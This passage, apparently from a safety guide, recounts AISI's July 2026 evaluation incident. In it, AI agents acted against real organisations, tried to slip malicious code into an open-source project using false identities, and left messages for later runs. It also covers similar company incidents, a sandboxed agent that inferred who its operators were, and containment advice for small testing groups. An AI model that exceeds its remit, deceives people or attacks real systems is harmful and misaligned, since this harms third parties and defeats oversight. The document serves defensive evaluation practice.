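### AISI's incident in July 2026

Testers with the best access have a different problem, because an unfiltered model that can use the internet may do harm during the test. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all, to compare the networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in ten of the runs.

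In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere. The runs influenced one another, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity.

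The agents got online through access that AISI had deliberately given them, not by escaping from their sandbox. AISI wanted them to be able to download tools as a human attacker would, and it had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models improved. A mistake in the task instructions also led some agents to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the exercise, although others misbehaved with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online.

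AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no system for monitoring this evaluation as it ran, so it detected the problem through general network monitoring.

Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools. GitHub, where much of the activity took place, confirmed that the activity broke its rules, which is some outside evidence that the events happened. AISI's explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain. AISI couldn't establish when the agents understood that their targets were real, and it planned an independent review with METR.

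AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluation work and had made the three changes it had promised: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations. Several AISI teams had spent about two months on this first phase, with help from the NCSC.

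Companies had similar accidents. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion column, reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. According to the column, an OpenAI model also attacked a real website from a supposedly isolated environment run by the security company Irregular. Irregular traced its customers' incidents to a fault in one test scenario, fixed it, told those affected and began further work to document and recheck its environments.

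Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but that average could mislead a small group. The risk was concentrated in environments with a fault, and a group with only one environment may have the fault in every run. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything until it told them, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a test stayed within its environment.

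Faulty environments also distort results. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. No one outside the exercise was affected.

### The risk for small groups

Anyone can now install Inspect and give an agent a command line within an hour or so. If AISI, Anthropic and Irregular all failed to contain their tests, a group of three students could easily fail too. The students probably won't have a security team to notice strange traffic. A user who supplies her own Docker configuration for Inspect can also accidentally give an agent internet access.

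Small groups have some protection from an incident like AISI's because they can rarely get a leading closed model with its classifiers off. But open-weight models come without a developer's hosted filters, and if they stay only months behind the leading closed models, small groups may soon be running models about as capable at hacking as those in AISI's incident.

Most of AISI's lessons have a version that a small group could follow:

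| What went wrong at AISI | What AISI changed or promised | A cheaper version for a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could reach the open internet | Detailed network controls, with a reason required for any access | Keep the sandbox offline and install the tools beforehand |
| Nobody was alerted until after the agents had acted | Monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run | Set short time limits and run tests only when someone can stop them |
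| Faulty instructions suggested that no permitted solution existed | Checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable | Have a person solve the task first |
| AISI had relied on the models to stay within the task | Limits set in advance, on the assumption that an agent may exceed its remit | Write down what is forbidden, and block it as well |

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, makes many of the same points for organisations that test AI models' hacking ability. It recommends limited permissions, passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsals of an emergency shutdown. It also cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more expensive approach. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several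 layers of isolation, and has its strongest models try to break out.

These publications and the free code in AISI's Sandboxing Toolkit are the best answer to the worry about small groups. Some of those groups would have tested agents anyway, with their own scripts and perhaps no sandbox, so Inspect's default Docker sandbox is an improvement for them. They can also learn from AISI's incident.

The reply is weaker for groups that would never have tested an agent without an easy tool, because for them any risk is new. It also doesn't cover tests that need the internet. A group can copy AISI's network rules, but it has to find its own people to watch the runs. Watching 34 runs of 15.4 hours one after another would take about 13 working weeks. One person can watch several runs at once, and software can do some of the watching, but somebody has to check that the software notices what it should.

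Isolating an agent doesn't keep all sensitive information from it either. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the Institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some research. A small group should therefore use a separate machine with no personal files or reusable passwords on it.

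The insurer can avoid most of this if the compliance officer replaces the tool that emails customers with one that only records what the agent would have sent. The test then doesn't need internet access, and the agent can do nothing worse than approve a fictitious claim.
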